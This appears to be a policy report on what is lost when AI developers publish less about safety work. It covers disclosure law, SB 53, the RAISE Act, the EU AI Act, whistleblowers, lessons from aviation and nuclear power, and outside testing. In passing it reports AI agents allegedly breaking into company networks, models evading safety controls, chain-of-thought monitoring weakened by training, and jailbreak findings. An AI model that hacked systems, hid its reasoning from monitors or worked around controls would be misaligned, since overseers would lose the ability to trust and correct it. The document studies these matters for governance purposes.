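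## What accountability loses, and what the law still requires

A published commitment gives outsiders a baseline for holding a developer accountable. They learn what the developer actually did and compare it with the baseline. If they can show a breach, the developer faces a fine, a lost contract or bad press. Charnock and colleagues similarly argue that disclosure in general leaves a record outsiders can use to check later claims and conduct.

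The probabilities of the steps multiply, so the chance of a penalty can't be higher than the chance of the least likely step. Suppose outsiders have an 80% chance of knowing about a commitment, a 50% chance of finding out what the developer did, and a 50% chance of proving that the two conflict. The chance of a penalty is then 20%, and if the fine is $1 million, a developer that breaks the commitment pays $200,000 on average. If the developer publishes less about its conduct and the chance of finding out what it did drops to 10%, the average falls to $40,000.

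Silence can also remove the baseline against which outsiders judge a developer's conduct. In the first version of its safety framework, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. In version 2.0, it promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place immediately. Two executives could approve temporary measures. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's own account of the revision, which ran to about 4,700 words.

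The new wording may have been sensible, since the temporary measures had to give the same level of assurance as the full ones. But anyone who relied on Anthropic's summary had no reason to ask about the change. A critic who later cited the first version to accuse Anthropic of failing to pause would have been relying on a promise no longer in the policy. Some commitments to pause remained until version 3.0, when Anthropic removed them and explained its reasons at length. Zhu points out that an auditor who works only from the current text accepts every unannounced change as the new baseline.

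When a safety commitment is vague, even someone with full access to the developer's records might be unable to tell whether the developer kept it. Stelling and colleagues gave all twelve developers less than 25% for how well they define the level of risk they will tolerate, because the frameworks often use words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

### Why American law can reward silence

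American law punishes companies mainly for false or misleading statements, and much less often for saying nothing. The leading recent case is Macquarie v. Moab, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2024. Macquarie Infrastructure owned terminals that stored a high-sulphur fuel oil. A coming international limit on sulphur in shipping fuel threatened demand for that oil, but the company did not discuss the limit in its filings. When it later announced that customers were renting less storage, its share price fell about 41%, and an investor, Moab Partners, sued.

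The court ruled unanimously that investors can't sue over a "pure omission" under Rule 10b-5(b), the main rule against securities fraud. They can sue over a half-truth, which is a statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. If an AI developer runs two tests for weapons risk and publishes only the reassuring one, that could be a half-truth. Publishing neither would be a pure omission, and investors would usually have no claim under this rule even if both results were terrible.

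Consumer law has a similar gap. In 1984 the Federal Trade Commission found that International Harvester's failure to adequately warn farmers that hot fuel could erupt from its tractors was unfair, but not deceptive. Unfairness is harder to prove because the commission has to weigh the harm against any benefits.

Recent lawsuits against OpenAI suggest that staying quiet about safety can protect a developer from some legal claims but not others. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued in November 2026 and accused the company of deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). A developer that had never made safety claims would have been harder to accuse of deception. But Florida's attorney general had already sued in June, alleging among other things that OpenAI failed to make ChatGPT's dangers clear to the public,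 as SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) reports. That allegation is about what OpenAI left unsaid, and American product law has long required sellers to warn of dangers they know about. Such claims work best for people a product has already injured and do little about test results that nobody outside the company has seen.

### When a developer sells shares to the public

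A developer must disclose more once it sells shares to the public, as Anthropic first did in November 2026. It must file a registration statement that describes the significant risks to its business. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the statement omits an important fact that the rules required, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. In Macquarie, the Supreme Court contrasted Section 11 with Rule 10b-5(b), which has no such provision for pure omissions.

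After the offering, the company must describe its main risks in its annual reports and update them. It can be liable if it presents a risk as hypothetical when it has already materialized. Facebook had warned investors that someone might misuse its users' data, without saying that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica already had. A federal appeals court allowed an investor lawsuit over this to proceed in 2023, and the Supreme Court left that ruling in place in 2024. An AI developer that warns its models "could" escape its controls runs the same legal risk if it knows one already has.

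These rules protect investors, however, so what a company must disclose depends on what matters to them. If a company finds that its model could help a stranger build a weapon, the public is at risk, but the finding may not affect the share price much unless it leads to lawsuits or regulation. Securities lawyers also tend to prefer long lists of general risks, with little detail about any particular model. Section 11 covers only the offering documents. For the annual reports that follow, investors who sue over missing information face the limits set in Macquarie, although the securities regulator can still enforce its own reporting rules.

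### What California, New York and the European Union require

The clearest duties to disclose safety work come from three newer laws: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. The two state laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and their heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The AI Act is binding, and a developer can show that it complies by signing a code of practice. Meta declined to sign in 2025, so it has to show compliance some other way. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier models, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the California and New York laws.

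The table draws on the enacted text in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the EU's Act and code.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| **Published** | Safety framework; a report with each new model that summarizes risk assessments, results and outside testing | Much the same, but the framework must go into detail | Summaries of the framework and model reports, only where needed to assess or reduce risk |
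| **Sent only to officials** | Incident reports; summaries of risks from models used in-house, normally every three months | The same | Full framework, model reports and incident reports |
| **Changes to the framework** | New text and a justification within 30 days | The same | Sent within 5 business days, with a changelog |
| **Deadline for incidents** | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
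| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **Whistleblowers** | Protects employees who work on the gravest risks | No section of its own | General EU whistleblower law applies |

For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or 0.01% of revenue, while the European maximum is $300 million, or 3%. Late amendments cut California's maximum from $10 million and made the assessments of in-house models confidential, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. In both states, only the attorney general can sue to collect these fines, and only large developers face them.

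The public will see little of what officials receive. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must report each year on the incidents it has reviewed, but only in anonymized and aggregated form. New York's first such report is due in 2028. Readers may learn how many incidents there were, but not which developers had them.

Both states also let developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. An investigator can recover the redacted text later, but can't recover information the developer never wrote down.

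New York's regulators have more freedom than California's to ask developers for information. In California, a developer can choose its own reasonable schedule for reporting on in-house models, but in New York the state has to agree to the schedule. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the state's Department of Financial Services may also consider additional reporting or publication requirements. The new office that will write the rules is part of that department, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). However, lawmakers dropped an earlier requirement for developers to hire outside auditors.

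### Whistleblowers

SB 53 protects employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" who report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. If a whistleblower's report contributed to the company's decision to punish them, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway.

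SB 53's whistleblower protections leave many people out. An engineer who works on a chatbot's speed and sees a falsified safety test has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Late amendments to SB 53 removed protection for contractors, who carry out some safety testing. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes how the changes narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. SB 53 also doesn't protect employees who go to a journalist, although the shortfall in OpenAI's computing pledge became public through insiders who talked to the press.

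New York's general labour law covers former employees and many contractors, which partly makes up for the RAISE Act's lack of a whistleblower section. The EU's whistleblower directive is broader still, and can protect people who go public if officials have failed to act or the danger is imminent.

### Enforcement so far

The first widely noticed public allegation of an SB 53 breach came in February 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in its framework. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to follow the framework's commitments, which SB 53 had made legally binding. The group could compare OpenAI's conduct with those commitments because OpenAI had published both the framework and the model's rating. It later made a similar complaint about the Astra models, but a watchdog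 can't sue under SB 53. Stelling and colleagues say it also remains legally unclear what counts as a developer breaching its own framework.

California Attorney General Bonta's November 2026 suit against OpenAI, over cyberattacks its AI agents carried out in the summer, is the most serious state action so far over a developer's safety testing. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), Bonta alleges that the company "misled and endangered the public" by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. He also says OpenAI withheld the full list of incidents it knew about, and answered subpoenas with little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*).

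No court has ruled on these claims, and Johnson's account of the suit does not mention SB 53. If the claims are true, they show how much an investigation can still depend on what a company chooses to hand over. An official needs to know an incident happened before asking for records of it. New York's law isn't yet in force, and Europe could not fine model developers before August 2026, so neither has much of a track record to judge.

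### Whether federal law will replace the state laws

A federal law could override, or pre-empt, all of this, and SB 53 has a clause making it inapplicable where this happens. In November 2025, 36 attorneys general sent a letter protesting a proposal to pre-empt state AI laws through the annual defence bill, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). The next month, President Trump issued an executive order aimed at taking control of AI regulation away from the states. New York's governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act little more than a week later, according to PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026).

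An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself; that takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. The conflict was still unresolved in October 2026, when WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) described a "growing tension" in American AI governance. A month later, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, still advised California on how to carry out SB 53 and described the federal government as grappling with similar questions.

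Officials in both states can also let developers follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of the state's, if it is at least as strict. New York would still receive a copy of each report, but under California's law a developer following the federal standard could stop reporting incidents to the state and still comply in full.

### Does required reporting make voluntary silence harmless?

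There is a reasonable case that, if the laws work, the public loses some interesting information but little protection when a developer stops publishing optional material. The laws cover the most serious risks, and officials can demand records that a journalist can't. Ziosi and colleagues describe the approach as trusting companies to design and disclose their own safety practices while giving government the means to check them.

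The attacks of summer 2026 are a hard test of that view. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office wrote in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that an experimental OpenAI model allegedly gained unauthorized access to several computer networks and spent days inside the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. People who asked for incident reporting had this sort of event in mind. Yet Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover it, and that the law's author, state senator Scott Wiener, called that a mistake.

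The law's definitions help explain such a gap. A "catastrophic risk" involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Most kinds of reportable incident require such a catastrophe, or at least one death or injury. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A model that breaks into another company's network may meet none of these conditions. Fifteen states eventually wrote to OpenAI to ask for information.

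The laws' main safety duties don't cover many other subjects, including bias, everyday misinformation and most harm to individual children. On those, outsiders may have only what a developer voluntarily reports. Even on subjects the laws do cover, developers have to publish only summaries. Charnock and colleagues found that neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies what information about in-house models developers should disclose or make public, so two developers could comply with the same rule while giving very different amounts of detail.

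The rules on changing a framework have not obviously worked either. Zhu compared revisions before and after SB 53 took effect. Developers left 60% of material changes wholly or partly unannounced in the three earlier revisions and 67% in the five later ones. The two groups include different companies, which makes them harder to compare. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind published a revision with an account of it in both periods. Their combined rate was 61% before and 63% after, as Anthropic's rose and Google DeepMind's fell. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law failed, but they show no sign of improvement.

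The laws' requirements make this result less surprising. SB 53 requires a developer to justify changes to its framework, and the EU code requires a changelog describing how and why the framework changed. A developer can satisfy both with a line such as "we made our safeguard requirements more flexible", leaving the reader to find out which requirements it loosened. SB 53 also lets the state fine a developer for breaking its framework, but the developer writes that framework. If it weakens a promise and publishes the new text with a reason, breaking the old promise is no longer an offence.

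### Requiring developers to list every change

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text. Under this rule, Anthropic would have had to write in 2024 that it was replacing one of its commitments to pause with a weaker promise to reduce interim risk, though it could still have made the change and defended it.

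Zhu suggests that a redline (a marked-up copy) would be enough. It would take little work, since the developer already has both texts, but it would not cover everything in the proposal. Zhu traced one of Anthropic's redlined revisions, from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found 15 marked passages. Six were editorial, and the other nine made up five material changes. Anthropic's two written summaries did not clearly identify two of the five. The redline marked all five, but Anthropic did not say in anything it published whether those two changes strengthened or weakened its commitments.

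A developer could therefore comply by marking hundreds of trivial edits and leaving the reader to find the few that matter. A separate list of material changes would help, but someone would have to decide what belongs on it. Whether a change strengthens or weakens a commitment is often arguable too. Of the 306 changes to existing commitments that Zhu traced, 54 made a commitment stronger in one respect and weaker in another. A rule would need a category for mixed changes, or developers would probably call most of them improvements.

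A list of changes is also of little use without the old text. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework has an itemized changelog covering four versions, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three from the site that hosts the framework, so nobody outside the company can check whether the changelog is complete. Any rule that requires developers to list changes should also require them to keep every earlier version public.

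The more serious problem may be that developers promise less in the first place, because they have to announce every retreat and can be fined for breaking their word. They might also keep an outdated test because dropping it would look bad on the list. There is some evidence against a strong effect so far. Developers were already using vague language before SB 53 took effect. Weakenings, removals and moves to another document made up 78% of changes to existing commitments before the law took effect and 72% afterwards, so the retreat did not speed up once the promises became enforceable. But developers knew that regulation was coming and may have adjusted early, and nobody can count the commitments they decided not to write.

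Fines for breaking a safety framework probably encourage developers to write vague promises, because those are harder to break. A duty to list changes to the framework probably gives them less reason to be vague, since they can change a promise without penalty as long as they list the change. Regulators worried about weak frameworks could therefore introduce the listing duty first and set minimum contents for frameworks before raising the fines.

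## What other developers and researchers lose

Lawmakers wrote California's SB 53 and similar laws mainly to inform officials and the public. Rival developers and independent researchers also learn from what a developer publishes, and these laws do little for them when it stops publishing. Some of that learning could continue through private sharing, as it does among nuclear power operators.

### How a published result reaches another developer

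The simplest way to use published safety work is to copy it. When xAI published its model card for Grok 4 in August 2025, it reported scores on a virology test and a test of honesty under pressure. Outside researchers had published both tests earlier that year, so xAI didn't have to invent its own, and readers could compare Grok 4 with other models.

Other developers can also learn from a published mistake where to look for the same fault. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor it for signs of bad intentions. If training rewards or penalizes the reasoning itself, a model may learn to write reasoning that looks harmless. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, a technical error had exposed the model's reasoning to the scoring system. The error had also affected two earlier models.

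Outside researchers then worked out how to catch such errors. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* suggests inspecting 100 random samples, or changing only the reasoning and checking whether the score changes. If an error affects 8% of episodes, the chance that none of 100 random samples would include it is about 1 in 4,000. An earlier error at Anthropic affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes, so the chance that 100 samples would have included it was at most 1%. The post estimates that one person could build a process to catch most such errors in a couple of weeks. Any developer that trains models in a similar way can use this advice, which nobody could have written if Anthropic had kept the error to itself.

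Publishing a practice can also pressure rivals to match it. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Governments were asking for such policies at the time, so we can't tell from the dates how much of this was imitation. Prominent companies probably influence others most. Ben Lewis, co-author of the study of the Dow Jones sustainability index, told the Alliance for Research on Corporate Sustainability that green practices "really take off" when companies like Walmart adopt them.

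### The joint evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models, with some outer safeguards relaxed, and published the results in August. OpenAI (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions over a user's, but generally easier to jailbreak than OpenAI's reasoning models. On questions designed to elicit made-up answers, the Claude models refused up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more false statements.

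Anthropic, in turn, tested OpenAI's models and found no severe misalignment in any of them, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). It found o3 the most robust, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more likely to help with misuse, such as by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

OpenAI learned that its automated grader had made errors in one jailbreak scenario, and once it allowed for them, the Claude models did about as well as o3. Anthropic had also tested situations, such as whistleblowing and bizarre behaviour, that OpenAI described as less conventional than its own priorities. It is harder to show that the exercise changed a model. OpenAI noted that GPT-5, released earlier that month, was less prone to flattery and misuse, but it said Anthropic's findings mostly matched work already under way.

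The two companies could have learned all this without publishing anything, but publication let everyone else see how two sets of tests could produce different assessments of the same models. Anthropic also released Petri, which uses AI agents to build test situations for other models. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes the tool as open source, so a university or a small developer can use it too.

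A clearer case of a publication prompting new work at a developer began outside the industry. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training GPT-4o to write insecure code made it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. By June, OpenAI had published its own investigation, which linked the behaviour to patterns inside the model and found that further training on a few hundred good examples could reverse it. A private channel between developers would not have carried Betley's result, because the researchers didn't work for a developer.

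### How much safety research stays inside

Outsiders can't count the studies that companies leave unpublished, but the published ones show how much the field depends on a few firms. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies and six leading American universities for *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They divided the credit for papers with authors from several institutions.

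| | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 11,973 | 32 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
| Meta | 64 | 12,584 | 196 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |
| Six universities together | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |

The companies wrote 30% of the generative AI papers in the table but received 60% of the citations. Safety and reliability made up about 16% of the companies' research and 12% of the universities'. Within that research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities. Citations partly measure fame, but the data left out the main version of an OpenAI alignment paper with about 13,000 citations, so the companies' lead is probably larger than these figures show. If one of these three firms stopped publishing safety research, other researchers would lose much more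 than its share of papers suggests.

Strauss and colleagues also found some evidence that publication fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. Their count again covers all generative AI research, and DeepMind had meanwhile taken on the Gemini product, so the drop doesn't show that DeepMind published less about safety.

Some subjects had hardly any public research to begin with. Only 67 of the companies' 1,527 papers dealt with high-stakes uses and harms such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Only four papers in the whole collection addressed moderation and filtering. Filters can matter a great deal, as they did for DeepSeek's R1, but developers building them have very little published work to learn from.

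*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), a smaller count that measures safety work directly, used a language model to classify the titles of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. The share about safety had risen at OpenAI, risen slightly at DeepMind and fallen steadily at Anthropic. A company's safety output can grow even as its share falls. If a company goes from 10 safety posts out of 20 to 15 out of 50, the share drops from 50% to 30%, but the number of safety posts rises by half. The analysis acknowledges that Anthropic's product teams may just have started posting more, and that a blog post isn't equivalent to a research paper.

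*On closed-door AI safety research*, the most direct account of unpublished work, says with confidence that the leading developers keep some safety research internal, but with much less confidence why. It suggests that lack of time and similarly innocent reasons probably explain most of it. One less innocent possibility it raises is that a company might hide a safety method it finds too expensive, because critics would otherwise ask why it doesn't use the method, but this is speculation and no case in the post confirms it.

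Secrecy wastes effort, whatever the motive. Outside researchers have to guess what the developers are doing, so they may repeat finished work or avoid an important problem because they assume a large company is solving it. An interviewee from the self-driving car industry complained that companies in the San Francisco area "just collect the same data over and over". Some duplication is useful, since an independent team may find an error in the original. The post also suggests that a company that has to build its own safety team may understand the methods better than one that copies them. Some results also spread informally, according to a former OpenAI employee, though that mostly helps people who work near each other.

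### What other industries learn from failures

There is good evidence from drug development that companies act on rivals' bad news. *Trials and Terminations* (Krieger, 2021) compared how often companies dropped their own drug projects before and after a competitor's project failed, with projects that had no such news as controls. Companies became more than twice as likely to drop a project if the failed drug was for the same disease and used the same technology. A rival's failure also reduces competition, which should encourage the others to continue, so they must have taken it mainly as information about the science. Krieger did not measure whether the decisions were right, and some companies may have abandoned drugs that would have worked.

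Space launches are useful to study because failures are hard to hide. In *Failing to Learn?*, Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai (2010) analysed nearly half a century of orbital launches worldwide to see which kinds of experience made an organization's next launch more likely to succeed. Organizations learned more from failures than from successes, and retained that knowledge longer. They also learned from other organizations' failures, but they learned less from small failures. In October 2002, a piece of foam broke off during the launch of the space shuttle Atlantis and hit a booster, and NASA kept flying. On Columbia's next flight, foam damage destroyed the shuttle and killed seven people, and the investigators made 29 recommendations. AI developers have had many more near misses than disasters, so they have to make a deliberate effort to learn from the near misses.

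The aviation industry set up a system for reporting near misses after one airline's warning failed to reach the others. In 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a hill near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, because the crew had misunderstood their clearance to descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same hill. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for telling other airlines.

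In 1976 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it because NASA, unlike the FAA, can't punish pilots. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send in reports, and NASA removes identifying details, issues alerts about urgent hazards and puts reports in a public database. The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. The system has received more than two million reports, but they can't show how common a hazard is because people choose what to report. The system's effect on safety is also hard to measure, since we can't compare aviation with and without it. Still, it shows that an industry can share safety lessons without revealing who reported them.

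### The nuclear industry's private channel

Nuclear operators show that peer learning doesn't always need publicity, but their industry also failed to pass on a warning before the Three Mile Island accident. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators misread the signs and cut back emergency cooling. The reactor was at low power and suffered no serious damage. An engineer at the company that designed the reactor urged his colleagues to warn other plants, but the operators of Three Mile Island, which had a similar reactor, never got the warning. In March 1979 they made much the same mistake, and part of the core melted.

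Later that year the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which every American nuclear operator belongs to. Its teams, which include staff from other plants, inspect and grade each plant. The institute shows the grades to the industry's chief executives but doesn't publish them. The industry's insurer also takes them into account, so a poor grade is both embarrassing and expensive. Joseph Rees, whose *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) is the standard study, credits the institute with a large improvement in safety. Managers could be frank with inspectors because newspapers wouldn't print what they said.

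AI developers lack several of the conditions that made this work. Nuclear operators mostly sold electricity in separate areas, so they lost little by helping another plant, and an accident anywhere could have closed them all. AI developers compete for the same customers. The institute's private channel also supplemented public reporting. A federal regulator required operators to report significant events, published the reports, and could shut a plant down.

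The closest AI counterpart is the Frontier Model Forum, founded in 2023. *On closed-door AI safety research* describes a March 2025 agreement in which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft committed to sharing information about threats, vulnerabilities and new dangerous capabilities. From what is public, the agreement doesn't seem to cover methods for dealing with those dangers, and it's unclear how binding it is. A commenter on the post asked how many staff the forum has, what its budget is and what its workshops have achieved. Outsiders need these answers before they can treat a developer's membership as a substitute for publication.

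Cooperation has grown since then. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, relayed a Bloomberg report that the three companies had been working together on safety for several weeks by mid-September. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported, citing unnamed sources, that they planned a standards body without government oversight, to start by early 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, wrote that it would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. The planned body is modeled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers but answers to a federal agency. Stan notes that the companies had wanted federal oversight too, until a draft executive order stalled.

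Existing private channels don't pass on warnings reliably. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI products. Eight had some arrangement for coordinating with other organizations, but recipients rarely shared reports with other affected developers. Some attacks work on many companies' models, and a researcher who finds one has to file a separate report with each developer, on forms that ask for 7 to 20 pieces of information. After consulting 49 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, Longpre and colleagues built a form that can send one report to several developers and databases.

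### When openness may raise the risk

Some information may be dangerous for rivals to have. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams racing to build a powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. In this model, the danger grows as teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities.

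Suppose two teams each care only about winning safely themselves, and capabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If neither team knows its own or the other's capability, each does best by choosing a safety level of 0.5, because a slightly higher level would lose as much in chances of winning as it gained in safety. If both capabilities are known, the weaker team drops safety entirely, and the stronger one can maintain only as much safety as its lead, which averages one third. The table also shows the results if capabilities vary twice as widely.

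| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, capabilities from 0 to 1 | Chance of disaster, capabilities from 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 33% |
| Both | 67% | 42% |

Most of the added danger comes from teams learning their own capability, which they will do regardless of what anyone publishes. News about the rival adds nothing in one column and about 8 points in the other. The model also covers only news about capability. A published method that reduced how much safety work slows a team down would let both teams be more careful without falling behind.

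The argument is strongest against publicizing unreleased models, since rivals can measure released ones themselves. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, for example, disclosed an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic could have given the same information to a regulator or evaluator without telling competitors how far ahead it was.

HEC Lausanne's *Left in the dark* (2016) presents a different argument, from management theory. It describes a model by Patrick Haack, Dirk Martignoni and Dennis Schoeneborn in which companies can ignore a responsible practice, adopt it for show or adopt it sincerely. If outsiders can't tell the last two apart at first, many companies adopt the practice for show. The sincere ones then push for transparency to set themselves apart, which forces the rest to improve. If outsiders had demanded proof from the start, most companies might never have adopted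 the practice at all.

This works only if companies seldom go straight from ignoring a practice to adopting it in earnest, and seldom abandon it once they start. Suppose 100 companies ignore a practice and, under full transparency, 3% of those still ignoring it adopt it in earnest each year. After ten years, about 26 have adopted it. Suppose instead that five years of secrecy lead 60 companies to adopt it for show, and five years of transparency follow. The total adopting it in earnest is then about 36 if half of the 60 follow through, but about 21 if only a quarter do. In this example, secrecy helps only if more than about a third follow through.

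AI developers don't clearly meet the second condition. Zhu's comparison of safety frameworks showed that they often weaken or drop commitments, so starting a practice doesn't commit a developer to keeping it. Twelve developers also have frameworks already, so it is late to argue for secrecy about whether they follow them.

### Who a private channel leaves out

How widely a developer needs to share a lesson depends on who could use it and who could misuse it:

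| What the developer has learned | Suitable channel | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How to carry out an attack that works on several models | Private, at least until the developers have fixed it | Few people can fix it, and many could exploit it |
| How far an unreleased model has advanced | Regulators and evaluators | Rivals might cut safety to catch up |
| A fault in training or monitoring | Public | Anyone who trains models may have the same fault |
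| A new safety test or tool | Public, with some questions kept secret | Outsiders can check it, but models could train on the answers |
| A safety method that failed | Public | Other teams can stop wasting effort on it |

Private sharing works best for urgent warnings to a known group of companies, but it leaves out developers outside that group. The post's list of signatories to the forum's 2025 agreement doesn't include xAI, Mistral or DeepSeek. The companies with the least developed safety work may most need to learn from the leaders, who may also trust them least. People who download and modify open models are even harder to include, because nobody has a list of them.

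University researchers and independent evaluators lose the most. They can't check results they never see, so developers lose these outsiders' corrections. The post on Anthropic's training error and Betley's work on GPT-4o both came from people who didn't belong to an industry forum. Such a forum could still share much of what it learns if, as in aviation, it published the faults and how to find them but kept the companies' names and any dangerous details confidential.

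## Which outside checks still work when publication shrinks

When a developer stops publishing its evidence, outsiders can test the model themselves or rely on someone the developer has given access. Either kind of check needs a stated claim to test and a competent, independent checker who can see the evidence and is free to report the result.

When a developer goes quiet about its safety work, outsiders lose both its claims and the evidence for them. A researcher who gets a model to help with a certain kind of cyberattack has proved the developer wrong if it said the model couldn't do this. If the developer said nothing, the researcher has still found a dangerous ability, but can't tell whether the developer knew about it. Without test results, outsiders also can't see how the developer reached its conclusions.

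Reduced publication affects outside experts less directly. They are as competent as before, but fewer of them can check the work, because only the few the developer admits can examine unpublished results. Those few need the developer's permission to come back, which makes it harder for them to be independent, and they usually work under an agreement about what they can say.

The main channels compare as follows:

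| Channel | Who sees what | Who pays | Who may publish | Who can redact or delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of released models | Anyone can see how the product behaves | The tester | The tester | Nobody |
| Contracted evaluators | The evaluator sees what the contract covers | Often the developer | Depends on the contract | Usually the developer |
| Embedded assessors | The assessor sees internal systems, documents and staff, within limits | Varies; METR took free model use from Anthropic but no fee | The assessor | The developer can redact; OpenAI can also ask for a delay |
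| Reports and tests for government | Officials see what the law requires or the developer offers | Taxpayers and the developer | Officials, mostly in summary | Officials, often to protect the developer's secrets |
| Auditors under the White House accord | The auditor sees what the company agrees to show | The developer | Nobody has a duty to publish | Left to each company |

### Testing the released model

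Outsiders can test a released model with little more than an account, and the developer can't edit what they write about it. If its weights are public, they can run the model on their own machines, as the federal government's testers could with DeepSeek's models.

Outsiders can test a closed model only as a finished product with its filters on, and the model can behave very differently without them. DeepSeek's R1 resisted jailbreaks well only with its filter on, so someone who tested only the company's chat service would have badly overestimated how well the downloadable version resisted them. Outsiders can't switch off a closed model's filters to find out what a thief or a careless employee could do with it.

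Outsiders may also misread their results. If Anthropic had not disclosed that it limited Claude Fable 5's help with building frontier models, a tester might have concluded that the model was bad at AI research.

Rare behaviour is harder still to catch. Suppose a model works around its safety controls once in 10,000 outputs, roughly the highest rate consistent with Anthropic's figure for Mythos 5.1. An outsider would have to examine about 30,000 similar outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A developer that monitors millions of outputs will see many cases, but if it doesn't publish them, outsiders are unlikely to discover the behaviour themselves.

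In September, Elon Musk called for the leading American and Chinese companies to test each other's models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Rivals have the skill and computing power to do this, as OpenAI and Anthropic showed in 2025 when they tested each other's public models. But each has a commercial interest in the other's results, so an independent party would need to review their findings.

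### Contracted evaluators

A contracted evaluator does a defined piece of work for a developer, such as testing one model or reviewing one report. It usually sees more than the public does, and the developer usually has some control over what the evaluator publishes.

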